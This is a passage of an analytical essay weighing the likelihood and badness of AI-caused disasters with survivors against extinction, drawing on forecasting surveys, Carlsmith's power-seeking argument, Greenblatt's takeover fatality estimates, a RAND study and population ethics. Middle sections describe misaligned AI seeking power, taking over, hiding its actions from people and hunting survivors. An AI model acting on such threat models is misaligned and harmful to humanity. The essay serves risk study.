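The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it surveyed them about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. That is close to California's threshold for deaths but 100 times its threshold for damage. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave such an event a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

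The panel also estimated the chance that AI kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the risk at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 in the slow scenario, and at 5% and 10% in the rapid one.

The smaller disaster is therefore 62 times as likely as the catastrophe if progress is slow, and about 12 times as likely if it is rapid. Both ratios are approximate because the 62% was not tied to either scenario. An expert who expected rapid progress would presumably also give a higher chance of a smaller disaster. That would raise the second ratio, but to no more than 20, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

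Some panel members thought smaller disasters would prevent larger ones, because governments would respond with protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, the ratio is high partly because smaller disasters happen first.

These questions cover catastrophe but not extinction. The tournament's AI experts gave extinction by 2050 a 1.1% chance. The panel's 62% for the smaller disaster is 56 times that figure, but the two estimates come from different experts, four years apart. The choice of experts appears to matter a great deal. In 2022 the tournament's AI experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. The panel's experts gave only 10% in 2026, even assuming rapid progress and after four years in which AI had improved enormously.

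### Surveys that combine extinction with disempowerment

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, has much larger samples but doesn't separate the outcomes. It collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in six leading AI venues. About 10% responded, and 1,580 people remained in the analysis.

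The main question asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% the year before, and the mean was 18.3%. Someone who answers 10% might mean 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment with survivors, or the reverse, so the answers can't show how likely respondents think one outcome is relative to the other, however many people respond.

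The researchers in the sample also disagree widely. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more. The median is therefore a poor guide to what a typical researcher thinks.

Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a Harvard University survey that used an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median audience member put the risk between 40% and 60%. People who attend a talk on AI risk are probably more worried than most, and the organisers had also added a condition to the question. The AI Impacts sample may be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are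 optimistic about what the field can achieve. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues it used.

Journalists also often fail to distinguish extinction from lesser catastrophes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that insiders exchange estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of doom, although some mean literal extinction and others something wider. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers about the "downfall of humanity", which it defined to include a permanent loss of human control over the future. A reader who saw only the headline figure could easily mistake it for the chance that everyone dies.

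People who disagree sharply about existential catastrophe may still agree about a wider range of harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study of people concerned about AI and people sceptical of the danger. The two groups' forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were roughly 20 percentage points apart. The institute also asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported wellbeing within 1,000 years. The sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. That agreement comes partly from the much longer period, so it doesn't prove that the sceptics expect lesser harms soon, but it does show that someone can dismiss extinction this century and still think AI has a substantial chance of going very badly.

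### Cutting a chain of premises at two points

A single person's argument can be easier to interpret than a survey if the person gives a probability for each step. In a report on power-seeking AI that he made public in 2021, Joseph Carlsmith divided the case for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. Hadshar quotes the first four. The table shortens Carlsmith's wording and shows the running product of his estimates.

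| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic position | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
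| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith gives his first four premises yields a 13.5% chance that power-seeking AI does at least a trillion dollars of damage. Including the fifth premise yields a 5.4% chance that it also permanently disempowers humanity, so the first outcome is 2.5 times as likely as the second. The difference, 8.1%, is the chance that AI does that much damage without permanently disempowering humanity.

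His chain covers only AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. It leaves out terrorists who use an obedient AI, and accidents in which the AI isn't seeking power. Either could do a trillion dollars of damage without permanently disempowering anybody, so his ratio is probably too low for AI disasters as a whole.

Carlsmith's figure is also hard to compare with the tournament's. Hadshar lists it, rounded to 14%, beside forecasts of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people. But Carlsmith's figure covers disasters that do a trillion dollars of damage, and cyberattacks or market failures could do that while killing very few people. The 14% would be an estimate of mass death only if almost every disaster that costly also killed hundreds of millions.

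In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his final estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. He didn't say in that update which premises' probabilities he had raised, and the ratio depends on which they were. If he raised only the first four, a final estimate of 10% would imply about a 26% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, and the ratio would stay at 2.5 to 1. If he raised only the fifth, the chance of the lesser disaster would stay at 13.5% and the ratio would fall to about 1.3 to 1.

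### How many people would die in a takeover

Carlsmith's fifth premise doesn't distinguish a future in which AI rules over billions of living people from one in which nobody is left. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates how deadly a takeover would be in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He guesses that if misaligned AIs had already taken effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die in expectation, and literal extinction would be about 25% likely.

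| Cause of death | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance that it causes extinction | Share of people it kills, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
| A motive to kill people or alter them beyond recognition | 8% | 4% | Small |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | No estimate | 5% | About 25% |
| All causes together | No estimate | About 25% | About 50% |

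Industrial expansion could kill people as a side effect, for example if factories and power plants heated the planet until the oceans boiled. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough, perhaps because several AIs were racing to expand and could not agree to slow down. The motive would therefore protect people in about 70% of takeovers (85% × 80% = 68%). He also gives a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, and some chance that the AIs would not want to expand quickly. These two possibilities lower the chance of mass death from expansion to about 25%.

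Like Christiano, Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill more people if the AIs are weak. He includes deaths from other AIs' failed takeover attempts, such as a pandemic that one of them released.

He puts the chance that a takeover kills everyone at roughly 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds another 25% or so of humanity to the expected deaths. About half of the expected deaths therefore occur in takeovers that leave survivors. A programme that made a takeover less deadly without preventing it could still save an enormous number of lives.

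Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic and gives no ranges. His figures are also higher because he counts it as death when someone's mind is changed without their consent so much that they become an extremely different person, and because he allows up to 300 years for extinction. He does not think moderate disagreement about the numbers should change what people do, because a takeover would disempower humanity in any case.

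Greenblatt's 85% chance that AIs would care about people at least a little drew the strongest dissent. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog would go no higher than 10% to 15%, reasoning that an alignment effort good enough to produce real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover too. If 15% replaces 85% and the rest of Greenblatt's first step stays the same, slight concern would protect people in only 12% of takeovers.

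In the forum discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, another commenter disputed the idea that a slight motive to spare people would lead an AI to do so. If sparing the Earth meant giving up one galaxy in a billion, the AI might still have a use for that galaxy that it valued more. Similarly, someone who likes peaches far more than apples buys only peaches, rather than spending a small share of their money on apples. Greenblatt answered that he meant an AI willing to give up about a billionth or a trillionth of its resources for people, and that the peach buyer has a different kind of preference. He added that even people who try to do the most good overall would mostly not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

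Greenblatt's reply explains what he means but doesn't establish how likely AIs are to have such a motive. The commenter thinks the motive comes from the way human minds work and is unlikely in an AI trained by reward. Experiments on today's systems can't settle this, because none of them has ever been in a position to give up resources on the scale of a galaxy. The estimated chance of extinction after a takeover therefore depends heavily on the probability of this motive, which nobody can measure.

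Applying Greenblatt's 25% to Carlsmith's 5.4% gives about a 1.4% chance of a takeover that ends in extinction and about a 4% chance of one that leaves survivors. If extinction followed 90% of takeovers instead, as someone who shared the dissenters' view might think, the chances would be about 4.9% and 0.5%. Changing this one estimate would therefore take extinction from a third as likely as survival under AI rule to nine times as likely.

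### Whether anything could kill everyone

The estimates so far leave open how an AI would reach the last survivors. Several teams in the 2022 tournament thought it would not bother, because millions of people live in very remote places and killing them would take a lot of effort for little gain. In 2025, a three-person team at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

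The team began by hypothesizing that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI conclusively threatens human extinction, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. It then examined three ways AI might cause extinction.

Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the team thought some people would survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did.

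Pathogens are more dangerous. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of 8 billion people to leave fewer than 5,000, the tournament's threshold. The team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

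Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction even if an AI accelerated it, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual production of plastic, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. To cause extinction this way, an AI would have to arrange the production of these gases without anyone stopping it.

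Vermeer concludes that extinction is possible, but that it would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident. An AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems involved, either persuade people to help it or hide its actions from them, and keep going after society had collapsed. An AI that did not meet all four conditions would not cause extinction, but it could still kill billions. For example, a plague that reached everyone except isolated communities would be far worse than any in history.

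The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI which had already taken control would have as long as it liked to find and kill the people who remained. It could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a pretext. Past genocides needed little technology once the killers controlled a territory.

The two arguments apply to different situations. RAND's obstacles are serious for an AI that people can still fight, because they could isolate themselves, shut down factories or cut off its power. The obstacles matter much less once nobody can resist. RAND's three means also leave out the one Greenblatt gives most weight, an industrial expansion that destroys human habitats without the AI aiming at extinction. Physical difficulty is therefore a good reason to expect that most disasters before a takeover would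 leave survivors, but it is weak evidence about what would happen afterwards.

### The ratios side by side

| Source | Lesser harm | Greater harm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament's AI experts, by 2100 | Over 10% of people die: 12% | Extinction: 3% | 4 to 1 |
| Tournament's superforecasters, by 2100 | Over 10% of people die: 2.13% | Extinction: 0.38% | 5.6 to 1 |
| Superforecasters best at predicting others, by 2100 | Over 10% of people die: 1.82% | Extinction: 0.088% | 21 to 1 |
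| Panel's experts, by 2050 | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage: 62% | Over 10% of people die: 1% if progress is slow, 5% if rapid | 62 to 1 or 12 to 1 |
| Carlsmith's original figures, by 2070 | Over $1 trillion of damage: 13.5% | Permanent disempowerment: 5.4% | 2.5 to 1 |
| Greenblatt, if AIs take over | Any takeover: 100% | Extinction: 25% | 4 to 1 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Does not separate the levels | Does not separate the levels | None |

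None of these ratios could have been below 1, because each lesser harm includes the greater one or is almost certain to accompany it. The ratios are useful for showing how much more likely the lesser harms are, which depends on where the threshold is set. Lowering it from the deaths of a tenth of humanity to 50 deaths makes the lesser harm more than 50 times as likely as extinction, up from about 4 times.

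Each of the tournament's ratios is also one median divided by another, which can misrepresent what the forecasters think. Suppose one forecaster puts catastrophe at 4% and extinction at 3%, a second puts them at 12% and 9%, and a third at 20% and 0.1%. The medians are 12% and 3%, a ratio of 4 to 1, yet two of the three forecasters think catastrophe is only a third more likely than extinction. The institute avoided this problem in 2026 when it estimated AI's share of all catastrophic risk by calculating each person's ratio first and then taking the median. The same method would give a better ratio of catastrophe to extinction.

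Comparing the expected deaths from each kind of disaster requires an estimate of how many people a catastrophe with survivors would kill, as well as the ratio of the two probabilities. The tournament's AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction and, by subtraction, about a 9% chance of a catastrophe with survivors. On those figures, catastrophes with survivors would account for more expected deaths only if they killed over a third of humanity on average. On the superforecasters' figures, the threshold is about 22%. For the superforecasters who were best at predicting others' forecasts, it is only 5%, which every catastrophe would exceed because the tournament counted only those that kill at least 10% of humanity. The forecasters were not asked how deadly a catastrophe with survivors would be, so the first two groups' figures don't show which kind of disaster would account for more expected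 deaths.

The ratios are most useful as a range for testing decisions. A funder could compare two programmes assuming 4 catastrophes for each extinction, then assuming 20, and see whether the choice changes. If it does, the choice depends on a number that about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters guessed in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

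## How much worse is extinction than a disaster with survivors who can rebuild?

Catastrophes with survivors may be several times as likely as extinction, but a funder could still put extinction first if it were bad enough to outweigh the difference in likelihood. When a disaster would kill nearly everyone, the few extra deaths can't make extinction much worse. Most people who think extinction is much worse think so because it would also prevent future generations from existing.

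### Parfit's comparison

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, compared three outcomes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked whether the gap between peace and the 99% war is greater than the gap between the two wars. He expected most people to say yes, but he believed the gap between the wars was much greater. Schubert explains in *Psychology of existential risk* (2018) that Parfit cared most about the future that extinction would destroy.

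Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and Parfit thought the Earth might stay habitable for another billion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a number. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, and each of them lives for a century, the total is

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

That is more than a million future lives for each person alive today. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports that Bostrom considers this a conservative estimate. Toby Ord makes a similar argument in *The Precipice* (2020). He adds that extinction would betray earlier generations, who handed down a project they expected others to continue.

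The argument still works with a much shorter future. The *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*, William MacAskill's book on longtermism, put the Earth's remaining habitable period at perhaps 500 million years, because the sun is growing brighter. Mammal species usually last about a million years. If a population a tenth the size of today's survived for another million years, its members would live about 775 trillion years in total, some 200 times as much as all humans have lived so far.

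People who hold a person-affecting view reject the calculation. They think an outcome is bad only if it is bad for people who exist or will exist anyway. Someone who never exists doesn't miss anything, so the 10¹⁶ lives don't count as a loss. If only the harm to people alive at the time counts, extinction is about 1% worse than Parfit's smaller war.

A strict person-affecting view also makes a slow recovery matter less. After a war that killed most of humanity, different couples would meet and have different children. A child growing up in the ruins a century later would not have existed without the war, so if the child's life is worth living, the war did not make the child worse off. Parfit thought this a serious problem for such views, because it seems to excuse nearly any damage to the distant future. People who instead simply add up wellbeing have to accept that an enormous population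 with lives barely worth living could be better than 10 billion people who flourish.

Some positions fall in between. Someone might give future people less weight than present people, or think extinction especially bad because it would end science, art and every unfinished project, however many people would have taken part. Someone with either view would rank extinction well above the 99% war without multiplying anything by 10¹⁶. All these positions also depend on what the future would be like, because preventing future lives would not be a loss if most of them were miserable.

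### What people answer

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's guess about how most people would answer. They changed "peace", which has pleasant associations, to "no catastrophe", and lowered the deaths in the smaller disaster from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and everyone dying last then said which gap was greater.

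In the British and American samples, the researchers randomly gave each participant one of five versions of the comparison. One was the plain version, another had zebras as the victims, and in a third the disaster sterilised people instead of killing them. A fourth included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including the possibility that survivors would recover. In the last, humanity would go on to a very long future without war, crime or depression as long as some people survived. The table gives the share of participants who thought the gap between 80% and 100% was the greater one.

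| Sample | Plain | Zebras | Sterilisation | Reminder | Utopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public (1,251 people) | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| American public (855) | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students (196) | 37% | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) | 86% | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | 95% |

Parfit was right about what most people think. Schubert and colleagues think participants who saw the plain version felt for the victims and did not think much about later generations. The zebra results support this explanation, since people presumably feel less for zebras. The British sterilisation results also support it, but the difference in the American results was small enough to be due to chance.

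The reminder about the long term is harder to interpret. It doubled the share in both countries, which suggests that many people had overlooked the future. But it included the words that humanity "could go on to a long future", which some may have taken as a hint about the expected answer. Not everyone who thought about the future agreed with Parfit, either. Even when told that a utopia would follow the recovery, about a quarter of the British participants and a third of the Americans thought the first 80% of deaths made the bigger difference.

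The 86% in the bottom row comes from only 28 people, whom the researchers recruited through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and groups concerned with existential risk. Their belief may have led them to work on existential risk, or they may have adopted that belief from colleagues.

Newer surveys suggest that people don't set priorities by multiplying probability by badness. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans to rank eight public issues. On average, reducing extinction risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median participant gave extinction a 5% chance within a century. In an earlier American survey by the same researchers, the median participant said the chance of extinction would need to be 30% for preventing it to become society's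 top priority.

The researchers then tried to change people's minds. Some participants first considered a risk to a city of one million, which made the scale of extinction easier to see. The median chance at which they thought extinction would become the top priority fell from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave it no more priority over other issues than before. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value. Their priorities did not differ from those of an untrained group, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group. Coleman and colleagues did not ask about disasters with survivors, so the 2019 experiments remain the more direct test of Parfit's comparison.

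None of this shows who is right. Popular answers could reflect a considered belief that present people come first, or a failure to think about the future at all. The reminder experiment suggests that both play a part.

### How survivors could lose the future too

Parfit's claim assumes that the survivors rebuild. If they never did, a war that killed 99% of people would be almost as bad as one that killed everyone. The essay *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* measures lesser disasters in "units of extinction", the share of the long-run future that each would destroy. On that scale, the 99% war might be 0.01 or 0.5, depending on what happened afterwards.

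A slow recovery is a very small loss on this scale. If humanity has 500 million years ahead of it, a delay of 5,000 years uses up 0.001% of them. Those 5,000 years might still be wretched for the people who lived through them.

A disaster would be far worse if the recovery went wrong. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, thinks the most important issue is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, and that they might be much worse for later progress than today's. Survivors might end up ruled by a warlord whose successors stay in power for a thousand years, or they might recover every technology but not the abolition of slavery. Both would count as recoveries in a survey that covered only whether industry returned. If people permanently lost control over their future, the loss could be as great as extinction, even with industry restored.

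Survivors would also face later dangers. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* defines recovery as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which a civilisation can cause its own collapse. By this definition, a civilisation that has recovered is about to become dangerous to itself again. The chance of a long future is then

P(long future after the disaster) = P(recovery) × P(long future after recovery)

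Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has an 80% chance of a long future if no disaster happens. After a disaster, it has a 98% chance of recovering, but the new civilisation is poorer and less trusting, and has only a 70% chance of lasting. The chance of a long future falls to 68.6%, a relative drop of about 14%. The risk of failed recovery alone would reduce it by only 2%. The new civilisation could also be more likely to last than the old one, if people who remembered the disaster took more care.

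### The evidence on recovery

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez estimates how likely the survivors of a collapse would be to die out within about a generation. She thinks extinction would be exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died and roads and power lines stayed intact, very unlikely if 90% died in a nuclear war that also cooled the climate, and fairly unlikely if 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 people. She expects the chance of extinction to pass 50% somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. According to the introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, no university has a department for studying life after an apocalypse, and Rodriguez may have spent more time on the prospects of recovery than anyone else.

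She is optimistic partly because the food and other goods the dead would leave behind might keep survivors alive for one to ten years, giving them time to learn to farm and fish. Between 1 and 2 billion people already live by subsistence farming, and many of them would need to learn much less. But some precedents are discouraging. The more than 100 well-equipped explorers of the Franklin expedition all died in the Arctic because they could not hunt like the Inuit, who had lived there for a very long time.

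Rodriguez's other main reason is that survivors would live in scattered groups, and all the groups would have to fail. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them do is

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03%

or about 1 in 3,000. If the same 8 million people lived in 80 groups of 100,000, it would be 45%, but Rodriguez doubts that such large groups would so often die out completely.

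The calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent, and Rodriguez warns that it underestimates the risk if their fates are linked. If a single cause had a 10% chance of killing every group, extinction would be at least 10% likely however many groups there were. Nuclear winter is unlikely to be such a cause, because it would affect some regions less than others. A hostile AI that stayed in control might be one, because the Existential Risk Observatory argued in its reply to RAND that it could hunt down survivors.

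Rodriguez's estimates concern survival, and rebuilding an industrial society is harder. *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a Happier World video that summarises MacAskill's chapter on collapse, argues that survivors would probably reindustrialise, though it might take centuries. It cites Hiroshima, which regained its population within about a decade of the atomic bomb, and the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans but did little to hold back the continent's technology or economy. If 99% of people died today, 80 million would remain, as many as in 2500 BC, but with libraries, machines and probably some engineers. The main obstacle the video identifies is a shortage of coal, which survivors would probably need to start again, because the deposits that are easy to reach are disappearing.

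In *How long until recovery after collapse*, Jehn starts from a worse position, a world of hunter-gatherers. He estimates from archaeological and historical data that survivors would take about 2,000 years to establish agriculture, another 2,500 to build a complex pre-industrial society, and 500 more to industrialise. The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, if conditions are good. Several regions built complex societies independently, so Jehn expects survivors to build them again if the Earth is still in reasonable condition. Industrialisation arguably happened independently only once, in Britain, and historians still disagree about why, so we can't tell from that one case whether it was likely or lucky.

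In a comment on the video, Belfield says that extinction after a collapse and a permanent collapse are both unlikely, but that nobody can rule them out. Kemp is more worried. According to the publisher's summary of *Goliath's Curse*, he expects a modern global collapse to be long-lasting and worse than any before it. Stephen Davies of the Institute of Economic Affairs points out that severe crises used to affect only parts of the planet, while modern ones can be global. This makes past recoveries much weaker evidence that survivors of a global collapse would rebuild, because nobody has seen a collapse with no outside world. Hiroshima had the rest of Japan to rebuild it, and after Rome fell, learning survived elsewhere.

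A 2% chance of failed recovery after half of humanity dies is reasonable only as an illustration, and preparation can change the actual risk. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a modelling study of collapse and recovery, treats both how much of civilisation people regain and how long it takes them as things that preparation can improve. It suggests "recovery kits" of essential knowledge and cites the Svalbard seed vault, which holds over a million crop samples. A longtermist might find such work attractive even though it would prevent no deaths in the disaster itself.

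### One example under different theories of value

Suppose extinction has a 1% chance of happening this century. A disaster that kills half of humanity has a 10% chance, and 2% of such disasters prevent recovery for good. In expected deaths, the lesser disaster is five times as important as extinction:

Extinction: 1% × 8 billion = 80 million deaths

Lesser disaster: 10% × 4 billion = 400 million deaths

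In expected loss of the long-run future, it is only a fifth as important:

Extinction: 1% × the whole future = 1%

Lesser disaster: 10% × 2% × the whole future = 0.2%

Someone who counts only present people should therefore put the lesser disaster first, and someone who cares mainly about the long run should put extinction first, even if they agree about every probability. People who care about both have to decide how much weight to give future lives. The next table adds the expected deaths to the expected loss of future lives, counting all lives equally.

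| Future lives at stake | Expected loss from extinction | Expected loss from the lesser disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 million | 400 million |
| 40 billion | 480 million | 480 million |
| 1 trillion | About 10 billion | 2.4 billion |
| 10¹⁶ | 100 trillion | 20 trillion |

The two are equal at 40 billion future lives, or about 300 years of births at the present rate of about 130 million a year. The table leaves out the people who would not be born while the population recovered, which matters if the future is short. If the disaster halved births for two centuries, the break-even point would rise to about 200 billion lives, or roughly 1,500 years. For someone who gives each future life a hundredth of the weight of a present one, the break-even point would be about 4 trillion lives, or some 30,000 years. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives is far above all of these.

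The ranking also depends on how fully survivors are expected to recover. For someone who cares only about the long run, the lesser disaster matters as much as extinction if it destroys 10% of the future's value, because it is ten times as likely. In the earlier case of a poorer and less trusting civilisation, the loss was 14%, which would make the lesser disaster 1.4 times as important as extinction. The threshold falls as the lesser disaster becomes more likely relative to extinction. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament thought a catastrophe with survivors was three times as likely as extinction, so it would have to destroy a third of the future's value to matter as much. If it were 20 times as likely, the threshold would be only 5%.

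### If the danger never passes

Bostrom's number describes how long the future could be. David Thorstad, a philosopher, argues in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022) that people who think extinction is likely should expect it to be much shorter. In his simplest model, humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and each century that it survives has the same value, v. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

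v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r

At a risk of 10% a century, that is ten centuries' worth. Now suppose that safety work cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, and does nothing about later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r, so the work is worth

f × r × v/r = f × v

Cutting this century's extinction risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century of human life, whether the risk is 1% or 50%. A high risk means there is more to prevent, but it also means that humanity will probably die out soon afterwards, and the two effects exactly offset each other. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century of human life, which is a great deal but less than 10¹⁶ lives.

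Later centuries might be better than this one. If this century is worth v, the second 2v, the third 3v and so on, and each carries a risk r, then safety work that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v/r. With a risk of 20% a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth half as much as this century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut would be worth 4.5 times as much as this century. Both values are larger than they would be if every century were equally good, but in both cases a higher risk makes safety work less valuable, which is the reverse of what most people who warn about extinction assume.

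The usual reply is that the risk will fall. Parfit and Ord both think that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, when it can destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to prevent this. If humanity survives this period, it may be safe for a very long time. The value of safety work then depends on how long the danger lasts and how low the risk falls afterwards. The table is based on an assumed risk of 10% a century during the dangerous period, including this century, and a programme that reduces this century's risk to 9.9%.

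| Length of the dangerous period | Risk per century afterwards | Value of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| It never ends | 10% | 0.01 centuries |
| 2 centuries | 1% | 0.09 centuries |
| 2 centuries | 0.01% | 9 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 0.01% | 1.4 centuries |
| 50 centuries | 0.01% | 0.07 centuries |

Someone can get an enormous value only by assuming that the danger will pass soon and that the risk will then become extremely small. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown this. Settling other planets, for example, would protect humanity from an asteroid, but it would help much less against a hostile AI that could also leave the Earth. Some AI researchers hope that a well-aligned superintelligence would end the dangerous period by preventing wars and stopping anyone from building a hostile rival. If so, AI is an unusual risk, because getting through it safely would reduce the others. But nobody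 has built such a system, and the probability that it would do this should be set well below one.

Even a modest probability that the risk will fall has a large effect, though. If there is a 10% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01%, and a 90% chance that the risk stays at 10%, the programme in the table is worth about 0.9 centuries on average. That is 90 times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay at 10%. In Thorstad's model, the case for putting extinction first therefore depends heavily on the forecast that the risk will fall.

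The model can also reverse the ranking in the earlier example. If the risk stays at 10% a century, humanity can expect about ten more centuries and 130 billion births. That is below the break-even point of 200 billion, so even someone who counts future people equally should put the disaster that kills half of humanity first. If the risk stays at 1% a century, humanity can expect about 1.3 trillion births, so that person should put extinction first.

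### Small chances of vast losses

Some people accept that the future could be vast but don't think that should settle what we do. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100 million would save 100 million lives in expectation. By that measure, the cut would be better than a programme certain to save a million people, even though it would almost certainly make no difference. Philosophers call it fanaticism to prefer a tiny chance of a good enough outcome to any certain but limited benefit.

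In *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), Hayden Wilkinson defends the view that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can be better than a high chance of a modest one. Most people would accept a very slightly lower chance of success in return for a far greater benefit. If they keep making such trades, they end up with a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, and if each trade was an improvement, this must be better than what they started with. To avoid that conclusion, they would have to refuse at some point to accept even a very slightly lower chance of success, however much greater the benefit. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism can end up making choices that depend on distant facts they can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient India.

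Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas examine the same kind of chain in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021). Suppose someone starts with a sure benefit, and each trade multiplies it by ten but reduces the chance of getting it by a thousandth. After 10,000 trades, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Accepting every trade is reckless because it gives up a sure benefit for a long shot, but stopping at any point is timid because it passes up a vast gain to avoid a trivial risk. The only other option is to deny that if B is better than A, and C is better than B, then C must be better than A. Beckstead and Thomas find all three unattractive. Calling an argument fanatical therefore isn't enough to refute it, though their result doesn't imply that anyone should gamble.

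Ignoring all chances below some cut-off is a form of timidity that works badly when many people contribute to one result. If 1,000 researchers each reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, together they reduce it by one percentage point. But if they all ignored chances below 1 in 10,000, each would conclude that their own work was pointless.

A more practical reason to distrust tiny probabilities is that nobody has evidence fine enough to tell a programme that cuts the risk by one in 100 million from one that raises it by the same amount. A safety technique might raise the risk, for example, by reassuring people into building something more dangerous. When it is uncertain whether an estimate should be positive or negative, multiplying it by 10¹⁶ only makes the uncertainty larger. Funders have a better basis for decisions when the estimated effect is larger, such as the 0.1 percentage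 points that Shulman and Thornley claim for their programme, because people can at least argue about a figure of that size.

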